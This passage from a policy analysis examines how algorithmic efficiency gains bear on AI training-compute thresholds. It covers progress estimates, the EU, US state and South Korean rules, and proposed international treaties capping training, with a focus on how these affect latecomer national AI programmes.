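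The result depends heavily on k, the effect of extra compute on scores. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall, and from Llama 3.1 alone a twentyfold fall. If extra compute raises scores only a little, as the Llama 3.1 models suggest, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold, so the data are compatible with no progress. Using only the models with the best algorithms for their time gives a higher central estimate, about ninefold.

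Scher's method needs fewer assumptions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of several score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The annual fall in required compute ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold across levels. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by his judgement of which levels were most reliable was about 60-fold. Both figures summarise the same data, so they are not a lower and an upper limit. His own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

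The lines can be steep for reasons that have little to do with algorithmic progress. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and it used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less, though algorithms don't improve tenfold in a week. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the tests. Still, a commenter who called the method unreliable expected the compute needed to match a 2025 DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, which is close to Scher's view.

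The most recent estimate is the Epoch AI essay's best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, which includes gains from post-training. Lower estimates are still common. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of about 3-fold to 4-fold. One is by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on the price of running models, not on training compute.

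### Where the gains come from

A tenfold gain each year would imply a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. According to the Epoch AI essay, changes in model design probably cannot account for so much, and much of the gain comes from better training data, including synthetic data. Some of that gain is an accounting effect, because when a large model writes the training data for a small one, the usual estimates leave out the compute used to train the large model. The EU's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but nothing in it suggests that a developer must also count the compute used to train someone else's model.

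Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older networks they replaced. The efficiency gain was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend five orders of magnitude further, to 10^23 FLOP, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year.

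If the pattern holds, developers with the largest runs gain the most from new methods, and a latecomer training models at 10^23 FLOP gains less than the headline rates suggest. Progress would also be uneven, since the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) and one change in the balance between model size and data accounts for most of the rest.

### A threshold that follows a capability

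Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor g every year. A threshold that starts at T0 and keeps covering that capability must then fall at the same rate:

T(t) = T0 ÷ g^t

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g per unit of time, it drops from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP after t = log(100) ÷ log(g), the solution to g^t = 100.

| Estimate | Fall per year (g) | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 | Range for g | Years across that range |
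|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 4.2 | 1.5–64 (revised) | 1.1–11.4 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2.6 | 1–50 | 1.2 to never |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10 | 2.0 | 2–50 | 1.2–6.6 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 1.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Scher, own view | 20 | 1.5 | 2–200 | 0.9–6.6 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 | n/a | n/a |

The fastest efficiency gains cannot last long for any one capability. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^20 in about three and a half years, which a single H100 could perform in three days. The compute needed probably falls fastest soon after a capability first appears, when the first developers' methods are still inefficient.

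Even the slow rates would matter a great deal to latecomers. Take again a firm whose largest run at the end of 2026 uses 10^24 FLOP. If its runs grow by a factor h each year while the threshold falls by a factor g, the two meet after:

years = log(threshold ÷ current compute) ÷ (log(h) + log(g))

| The firm's growth each year | 10^26 stays fixed | Threshold falls 3-fold a year | Threshold falls 10-fold a year |
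|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold (budget stays the same) | 11.5 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |

If the threshold falls threefold a year, the firm, on a flat budget, loses its exemption in early 2030 rather than mid-2038. If it falls tenfold a year, the firm loses it in 2028 with a model trained with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than SK Telecom's A.X K1.

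So premise 2, that the threshold will stay out of latecomers' reach, depends much more on the threshold's purpose than on how quickly latecomers grow. If regulators committed to lowering the threshold as a given capability took less compute to reach, few serious national programmes would stay exempt for more than a few years. Lawmakers may not be inclined to do that, although some treaty proposals already rely on this reasoning.

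### Access for followers, new capabilities for leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the same progress can be a reason to either raise or lower a threshold. Its measure is the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on compute, which rises with cheaper chips as well as with algorithmic efficiency. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

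When algorithmic efficiency improves, the cost of reaching a given performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer that keeps its budget the same also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. In their example, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all want some capability X. The large investor gets it first, then the company, and eventually the individual can afford it too. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can reach.

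The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues allows a rough estimate of both effects together. On their scale, a developer with constant training compute still improves by about 0.3 points a year through better algorithms and data, while the leaders, who also add compute, improve by about 0.55. Our latecomer with a constant compute budget therefore gets better models but falls further behind. Even this progress assumes that it can learn the leaders' methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023.

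The access effect is a reason to lower the threshold. If a regulator is worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that capability is no less dangerous when a smaller developer reaches it. The threshold then has to fall with the compute needed to reach the capability, as in the formula above.

The performance effect favours raising the threshold. New and poorly understood capabilities are likely to appear first in the largest models, so a regulator looking for early warnings should concentrate on those. Over time, a fixed threshold also catches models well behind the frontier, whose abilities regulators have already had time to study. Heim and Koessler add that if such models turn out to be harmless, the threshold should rise to exclude them.

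The two policies diverge quickly. If both start at 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, then by the end of 2029 a threshold that falls threefold a year would be at 3.7 × 10^24, below the training compute of Switzerland's Apertus. One that rises fivefold a year with the frontier would be at 1.25 × 10^28, about 25 times the compute of the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. If a latecomer knows only that governments intend to "update" the threshold, it knows very little about its future obligations.

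Heim and Koessler regard the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. A capability may become less dangerous as society adapts to it. Leading developers can also use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Such defence is more plausible in computer security than in biology, where even a very good model may not quickly find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design. The case for lowering a threshold as a capability comes to need less compute is therefore strongest for the few capabilities that favour attackers.

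Cheaper chips bring more developers over a fixed threshold without making a model of a given size more dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept that this may be a reason to raise the threshold and spare smaller developers, but point out that society would then be taking on more risk.

### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

The formula assumes that pre-training compute largely determines capability. That was a better assumption before late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving problems.

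The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that reinforcement learning improved early reasoning models' results on maths and science tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. A model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of reinforcement learning has a total of 6 × 10^24, below the European threshold for systemic risk. On those tests, however, it might match an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^25. The European and Californian definitions include reinforcement learning in the total, but that doesn't solve the problem if each operation of reinforcement learning adds much more capability than an operation of pre-training.

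According to Ho and colleagues (2025), the leading models' scores improved by 0.35 points a year before the spring of 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. Every record-setting model after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the speed-up came some months before the first of these models. In simulations with no speed-up, the team's method still detected one 38% of the time. There is also too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend in its efficiency.

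Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. It can produce a longer chain of working, or make many attempts and choose the best. Training totals don't include this compute. A.X K2 has 33 billion active parameters, so generating one token takes about 6.6 × 10^10 operations. A hundred attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, take 6.6 × 10^17 operations, less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model. Renting the chip for this would cost about $3.30, even if it ran at a tenth of its peak speed.

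*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could become as powerful as models above it if it is given more computing when it is used. However, a weaker model eventually stops improving unless engineers find ways to use the extra computing. The paper expects that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount could waste most of it. Counting use-time computing toward the threshold would be awkward, since the same model could then be above it for one customer and below it for another. One possible fix is to keep the 10^26 FLOP threshold for pre-training and add a lower one for some other systems. Latecomers would lose the most from this, because their models are the ones that fall between the two thresholds.

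### Is compute still a good enough proxy?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". The paper adds that fine-tuning can change what a model does with very little extra compute.

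Two models in Scher's data show that a newer model can be more capable despite using far less training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored between 25 and 30 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9. The European rules presume that the Llama model poses a systemic risk, but they don't presume this of the DeepSeek model unless its further training and synthetic data more than doubled its total compute. The index exaggerates the gap in capability because it includes recent kinds of task that few developers trained for in 2024, but the DeepSeek model is almost certainly more capable.

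*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models for closer attention. Heim and Koessler argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which is only to pick out models for examination. They also distinguish algorithmic progress from evasion, because at any given time a developer who cuts training compute without better methods gets a worse model. They expected post-training to make models more capable, but not enough to skip several generations of scaling. They wrote in August 2024, just before the first reasoning models, but a roughly tenfold gain is still compatible with that prediction.

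Heim and Koessler also argue that the alternatives are worse for this purpose, and they advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Effective compute would track capability more closely, but a regulator would have to choose a test to measure it against, wait for a finished model, and obtain commercially sensitive details of the developer's methods. Developers could also deliberately make a model perform badly on the chosen test.

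The defence works better for models that a threshold catches by mistake than for those it misses. An examination can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, at some cost to its developer. A dangerous model below the threshold may never be examined unless the authorities can single it out by other means, as the European Commission can. Such misses matter more as small models become more efficient, and lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy.

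Lowering the threshold would increase the first kind of error, to which latecomers are especially exposed. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer whose methods are a year behind the leaders' needs three times as much compute for the same result, so its 10^25 FLOP model is about as capable as a leader's model of 3.3 × 10^24. At a tenfold annual gain, it is about as capable as one of 10^24. Under the European rules, the latecomer would take on systemic-risk duties for its model while the leader's equally capable model stayed below the threshold.

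## Whether thresholds ratchet downward

Better algorithms give regulators a reason to lower their thresholds, but whether governments will do so is mostly a political question. Critics who expect a downward ratchet need four things to be true:

1. Threshold laws aim at some dangerous capability.
2. Developers need less compute each year to reach that capability.
3. Regulators will lower the threshold to keep covering it.
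4. They will not raise it again.

The claim about compute is safe enough to accept, even though central estimates of the yearly fall range from threefold to sixtyfold. The other claims are about what lawmakers want and what officials do, and three years of rule-making provide some evidence on both.

### What the laws aim at

The EU AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, and Heim and Koessler conclude that its target moves with the frontier. They argue that if lawmakers had meant the frontier on a particular date, the Act would have named the date so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them. On their reading, the Commission would have to raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow.

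In 2023 the threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a fifth of the compute used to train the largest model, Gemini Ultra. A fifth of the largest training run Epoch AI knows of today would be 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold has fallen roughly tenfold relative to the largest known run.

Erben and colleagues recommend a similar policy for practical reasons. Tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as algorithms improve, so they would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025.

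The Act's clause on updates mostly supports the same conclusion. According to the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The clause lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to amend them, and the critics give the same reason for lowering the thresholds. But to justify a cut under the Act's definition, the Commission would have to show that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP commonly match the best in the world, which is hard to show while the leaders have good algorithms and far more compute.

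Heim and Koessler think a threshold below the frontier could be justified as a margin of safety if society adapts too slowly to what models can do. In 2024 they put this lower tier at 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the Swiss model and most of the Korean ones.

The American state laws fit the critics' argument better, because their main concern is catastrophic harm. California defines it by fixed figures for casualties and damage, which don't rise as frontier models improve. A regulator who takes those figures seriously has to care about any model that could contribute to harm on that scale, however old its capabilities are.

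California came close to writing a falling compute threshold into law. SB 1047, the AI safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26, so the compute level would have fallen automatically as algorithms improved. Legislators removed that clause and added a condition that training had to cost more than $100 million, which works in the opposite direction. At $1.80 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million pays for about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If chips keep improving at the current rate, it will pay for about 4 × 10^26 in 2030.

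### The record since 2023

The table lists the main rules and formal requests that set, moved or tried to move a threshold for large general models.

| Date | Rule or request | Compute threshold | Direction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | New | Early sight of models larger than any then in existence |
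| June 2024 | EU AI Act | 10^25 | New | Cover models already at the frontier |
| September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | 10^26, plus $100m training cost | Never became law | Governor objected to regulation by size |
| January 2025 | Revocation of the US order | None | Removed | Change of president |
| January–July 2025 | French and German requests to the Commission | Above 10^25 | Up, without result so far | Lighter burden on local firms |
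| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | 10^26 | New, same figure as SB 1047 | Transparency from the largest developers |
| January 2026 | South Korea's decree | 10^26 | New, ten times the EU figure | Industrial promotion |
| March 2026 | Amendment of New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, without the clause on distilled models | Narrower | Closer match with California |
| 2026 | Illinois' SB 315 | 10^26 | New, same figure as California | Transparency, with audits |
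| July 2026 | EU Digital Omnibus | 10^25 | Unchanged | Simplification of other parts of the Act |

No government in the table lowered a general threshold it had already set. The two changes that took effect, in Washington and New York, reduced the number of models covered. California, South Korea, New York and Illinois all legislated after the EU and chose the American figure over the EU's. None of these laws has a counterpart to the 10^24 FLOP treaty limit that MIRI researchers propose.

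The reasons behind these decisions are less reassuring for latecomers than the numbers. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That is an argument for covering more developers. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped a protection for firms that adapt other people's models. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no such minimum, so on paper it reaches smaller fine-tuning projects, and the rules on fine-tuning are the ones that matter most to latecomers.

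South Korea's choice of a 10^26 threshold had more to do with industry than with risk. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min's opinion piece on the draft decree, argues that the government picked this figure so that very few models would ever qualify. The science ministry's documents compared the grace period on fines to a regulatory moratorium. It looks doubtful that the number of qualifying models will stay that low, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A government that set a high threshold to protect its companies could also change it when its priorities change.

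In Europe, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a French government paper that asked the Commission to update the figure before the duties began that August. By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of AI, also supported a revision. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for 10^26.

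Governments, companies and at least one prominent safety advocate all wanted the threshold revised, but it stayed at 10^25. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still had not committed to a change. In July, the Parliament and the member states amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) without changing the threshold.

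This supports a weaker version of the critics' last claim, namely that regulators are slow to raise a threshold even when many people ask them to. A growing developer can reach a fixed threshold even if regulators never lower it. Since 2023, the European threshold has fallen from a fifth to a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run, without any amendment.

### Powers to go lower without a new law

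The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts on its own under powers in the original law. The Parliament, or a large enough majority of member governments, then has three months to block it and can extend that period. The clause does not limit the Commission to raising the figure. The official text still had 10^25 on 27 July 2026, so the Commission had not changed the compute threshold by then.

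The European Commission can also designate an individual model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, set out in an annex to the EU AI Act, include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A small developer with a popular product could reach that figure with a model trained using 10^24 FLOP, although the Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria and make a formal decision.

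The CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study, published by the Commission's own research centre, that treats the number of users as a key indicator of systemic risk. But the internal note of February 2026 lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. The Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model below 10^25 so far.

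Designation both helps and hurts latecomers. It lets the Commission deal with one dangerous small model without lowering the threshold for everyone, which removes much of the case for a general cut. But it is harder for the affected firm to plan for than a fixed threshold.

The Commission can also change what counts towards the 10^25 threshold. In 2025 it considered an approach under which a firm that modified another developer's model could take on systemic-risk duties if their combined compute exceeded the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* objected that a tiny modification could then bring a small firm under the full rules. The final guidelines instead use the one-third test, which is much less demanding for firms that adapt existing models.

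South Korea's government could also act quickly, because its figure is in a decree, not the Act. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. In its first recommendations, the department will have to take a position on whether better algorithms call for a lower figure. New York has a new office that can write further rules, but an agency normally can't change a number fixed by statute. The same applies in Illinois.

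Courts could hold developers liable for models below any threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that judges might treat training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then face some risk of liability even where it had no statutory duties.

Regulators who lose confidence in a threshold may replace it instead of lowering it. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025) and found them divided over the role of training compute. Some valued it because outsiders can check it, while others expected compute thresholds to become ineffective quickly. The industry paper proposed giving developers the option of a capability test. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the Canadian AI developer Cohere,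 suggests dynamic thresholds. Heim and Koessler describe one set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest model to date, which regulators could still adjust. None of these is a downward ratchet, but a capability test could cover an efficient latecomer that a compute threshold misses.

### How much three years can show

The absence of cuts so far is weak evidence about the next decade. The US order lasted about 15 months. By early October 2026, the EU Act had been in force for a little over two years, California's law for nine months and South Korea's for about eight and a half months. These four periods add up to roughly five years in which a government could have lowered a threshold in force.

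If each government has a 10% chance of lowering its threshold in any given year, the chance of seeing no cut in five years is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the record fits that rate. Over ten years, though, the same rate gives a 65% chance that a given threshold falls at least once. A yearly chance of 30% fits less well, because it would produce no cuts in five years only 17% of the time. Governments also copy one another, so treating the five years as independent overstates the evidence. The record is some evidence against a fast ratchet, but it is little evidence for or against a slow one.

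Regulators have also had little enforcement experience from which to learn whether models below the threshold are dangerous, since they have barely started examining those above it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers began only on 2 August 2026. South Korea has suspended its fines, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect.

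The conditions for a ratchet are also recent, so the 10^26 FLOP threshold has not yet had a real test. Regulators would have to judge a capability dangerous in a model above the threshold, then see a much smaller model reach it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 became one of the first models above 10^26 FLOP only in early 2025. If the compute needed for its capabilities falls threefold a year, a developer could match them with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2027 and less than 10^25 in late 2028.

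### After a serious incident

A disaster could change the direction of thresholds faster than any review clause. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier AI, uses American drug law as its example. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

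That law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials. The agency's powers have expanded further since then, which is the pattern critics of thresholds expect. The parallel is limited, though, because Congress had favoured drug legislation for some time before 1937, and the deaths that year sped up a change many lawmakers already wanted. In AI, existing proposals include a higher European threshold as well as stricter rules.

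Whether an incident led lawmakers to lower a threshold would depend largely on which model caused the harm. If it was a leading company's model, a lower threshold would not have prevented the harm, and lawmakers would be more likely to add audits or licences for developers already above the threshold. This would have little effect on latecomers unless they were about to cross it. If the model had been trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have fallen below every existing systemic-risk or frontier threshold, and lowering the threshold would be the obvious response. That would also bring in Apertus and perhaps some of the Korean models, whose developers had nothing to do with the incident.

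Lawmakers might prefer a low threshold for one kind of model. The 2023 US order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure that such thresholds make sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a rule strict enough to cover them would apply to many more developers. If lawmakers adopted such a rule after a biological incident, it could cover a university laboratory that had never trained a language model but not South Korea's much larger language models.

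## Proposed treaties that would cap training below the frontier

The threshold laws in force impose duties on developers but do not prohibit training. Several proposed treaties would prohibit training above a compute limit, and some set that limit below the compute used to train models that latecomers have already built.

The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI, which argues that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) could wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty with commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until the world could build it safely, which might take decades. These are the main rules:

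| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster faster than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Using models that already exist | Allowed, whatever their size |

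For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the coalition's technical body all its code and training data. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the site, and either country could refuse permission. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run and ask for copies of the model.

The limit on clusters is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that that many chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a developer hiding from inspectors would make slow progress. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one university building would exceed the cluster limit.

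The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis. The research limits matter a great deal to latecomers, because a country short of chips has good reason to specialise in efficient training. The limits on chip work might also prevent Malaysia from designing a successor to its first advanced AI chip.

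### Why the limit is so low

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is 1/500 of the compute used in the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice and acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Researchers can predict how a model's error falls as compute grows, but they don't know what level of error corresponds to a dangerous ability. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

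MIRI would rather set the limit too low than too high, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It concedes that too low a limit would sacrifice a huge amount of value. It also says that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense it worries about. The agreement would therefore stop latecomers from training models that its own designers considered safe, to keep a margin of safety.

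Part of that margin allows for better algorithms. MIRI assumed the agreement would take effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the older methods. If it falls tenfold a year, the run would match one of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would limit research to slow algorithmic progress, rather than lower the threshold every year. They explain that if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. The downward ratchet is based on the same reasoning.

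The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, which in practice would usually mean lowering it. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Any lasting increase would also need both countries' approval.

### What a national programme could still train

The next table applies these limits to the models estimated earlier, as if their developers were starting work after the agreement took effect.

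| Planned model | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small Tamil model like Tamil-800M | 1.6 × 10^19 | No approval needed |
| Singapore's SEA-LION 7B | 4 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 7B | 2.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| India's Sarvam 105B | 0.5–1.3 × 10^24 | Needs approval or prohibited |
| South Korea's A.X K2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Switzerland's Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
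| South Korea's planned frontier model | About 4 × 10^25 | Prohibited |

A programme could shrink a project to fit under the cap. SK Telecom could train a model with as many active parameters as A.X K2, but on 5 trillion tokens instead of 8.2 trillion. The Swiss team behind Apertus would have to cut its training data from 15 trillion tokens to 2.4 trillion, which would probably make the model much worse. Developers could train a model with 7 billion parameters on up to 24 trillion tokens, so good small models would still be possible if the inspectors approved them.

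The limit for adapting a foreign model is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that allows about 240 billion tokens of further training. If Latam-GPT's developers wanted to use a trillion tokens, they would need about four times the limit. Most projects for a single language need far less. Training the Llama model on the 4 billion tokens used for Tamil-800M would take 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval.

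Latecomers could keep using Apertus and the Korean models if these existed when the agreement began. But leading companies would also keep their models, which took up to several hundred times as much compute to train. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They would let people keep using these models, partly because many are open-weight and their owners cannot recall the copies.

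An exemption for a national language model would be hard to get. The technical body could allow larger runs for activities it considered safe, and the draft names safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A general-purpose model in Hindi or Portuguese doesn't fit this list well, because it could help develop other general-purpose models. Even an approved run would conflict somewhat with the aims of a sovereign AI programme. The Saudi government, for example, would need written permission from the United States and China to train another ALLaM 7B, and would have to let the technical body's staff examine the data.

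### Countries without a vote, and countries outside

The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement, and each would have a veto. The council could admit others, and Scher and colleagues expect the candidates to be powerful states or those with leverage over AI development. Any party could propose amendments, but only the council could adopt them, and they would bind every party. Council members would pay for the regular budget, so poor countries outside the council would not have to contribute to it.

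The draft has no article on sharing the benefits of AI and no special terms for developing countries. Its preamble refers to preserving access to the benefits, but the owner of a model would decide who could use it. The draft comes closest to sharing benefits in an appendix on a possible path to the agreement, which mentions pooled resources for nations that can't afford their own programme.

Chip sales between members would normally be approved, and sales to other countries refused. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, though according to the commentary, members could also ban this and stop outsiders from using AI models online. MIRI argues elsewhere that the agreement can work without every country if a coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

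A country that stayed out would face a shortage of chips and could also be punished for training large models. The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Members could respond with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes on data centres. Read literally, this would apply to a university consortium in a non-member country that repeated the training of Apertus. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate, so an attack on such a project seems very unlikely, but the host government would be relying on other countries' restraint.

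Leaving would also be difficult, because a member would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, surrender or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit. A government that joined to get chips would therefore lose them if it left because of an amendment it could not block.

### Other treaty proposals

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed other proposals and found that most set lower thresholds than existing laws do. They discuss Tolga Bilge's draft treaty on AI safety and cooperation and a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. A third proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international body certify countries and would restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed certification.

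Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global limit two years before MIRI, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Their treaty would regulate models trained with more than 10^21 FLOP and ban training, possessing or using those above 10^24. Companies like OpenAI and Google would have to shut down their best models, and so would the Swiss and Korean developers. The parties would meet every year to review the ban's threshold and promise to work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally.

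Scholefield and colleagues propose their own conditional AI safety treaty, which has no fixed compute threshold. National AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) would set the threshold and could revise it. Developers above it could continue if audits found the risk acceptable. Otherwise, governments would have to pause development.

The table shows what each proposal would mean for a new model the size of SK Telecom's A.X K1, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

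| Proposal | Thresholds (FLOP) | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 and 10^24 | Prohibited, including its use |
| Bilge | 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 | Only a joint international laboratory could train it |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | Developer needs a licence |
| MIRI | 10^22 and 10^24 | Prohibited |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Below the compute threshold, but other criteria could cover it |
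| Conditional treaty | Left to safety institutes | Depends on the threshold, then on the audits |

PauseAI's other criteria are the number of parameters and whether a model is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Counting parameters would hurt the Korean teams. A.X K2, one team's mixture-of-experts model, has more than five times as many parameters as Mistral Medium 3.5 but probably took at most about a quarter of the compute to train. According to Scholefield and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, prefers compute because it is easier to monitor.

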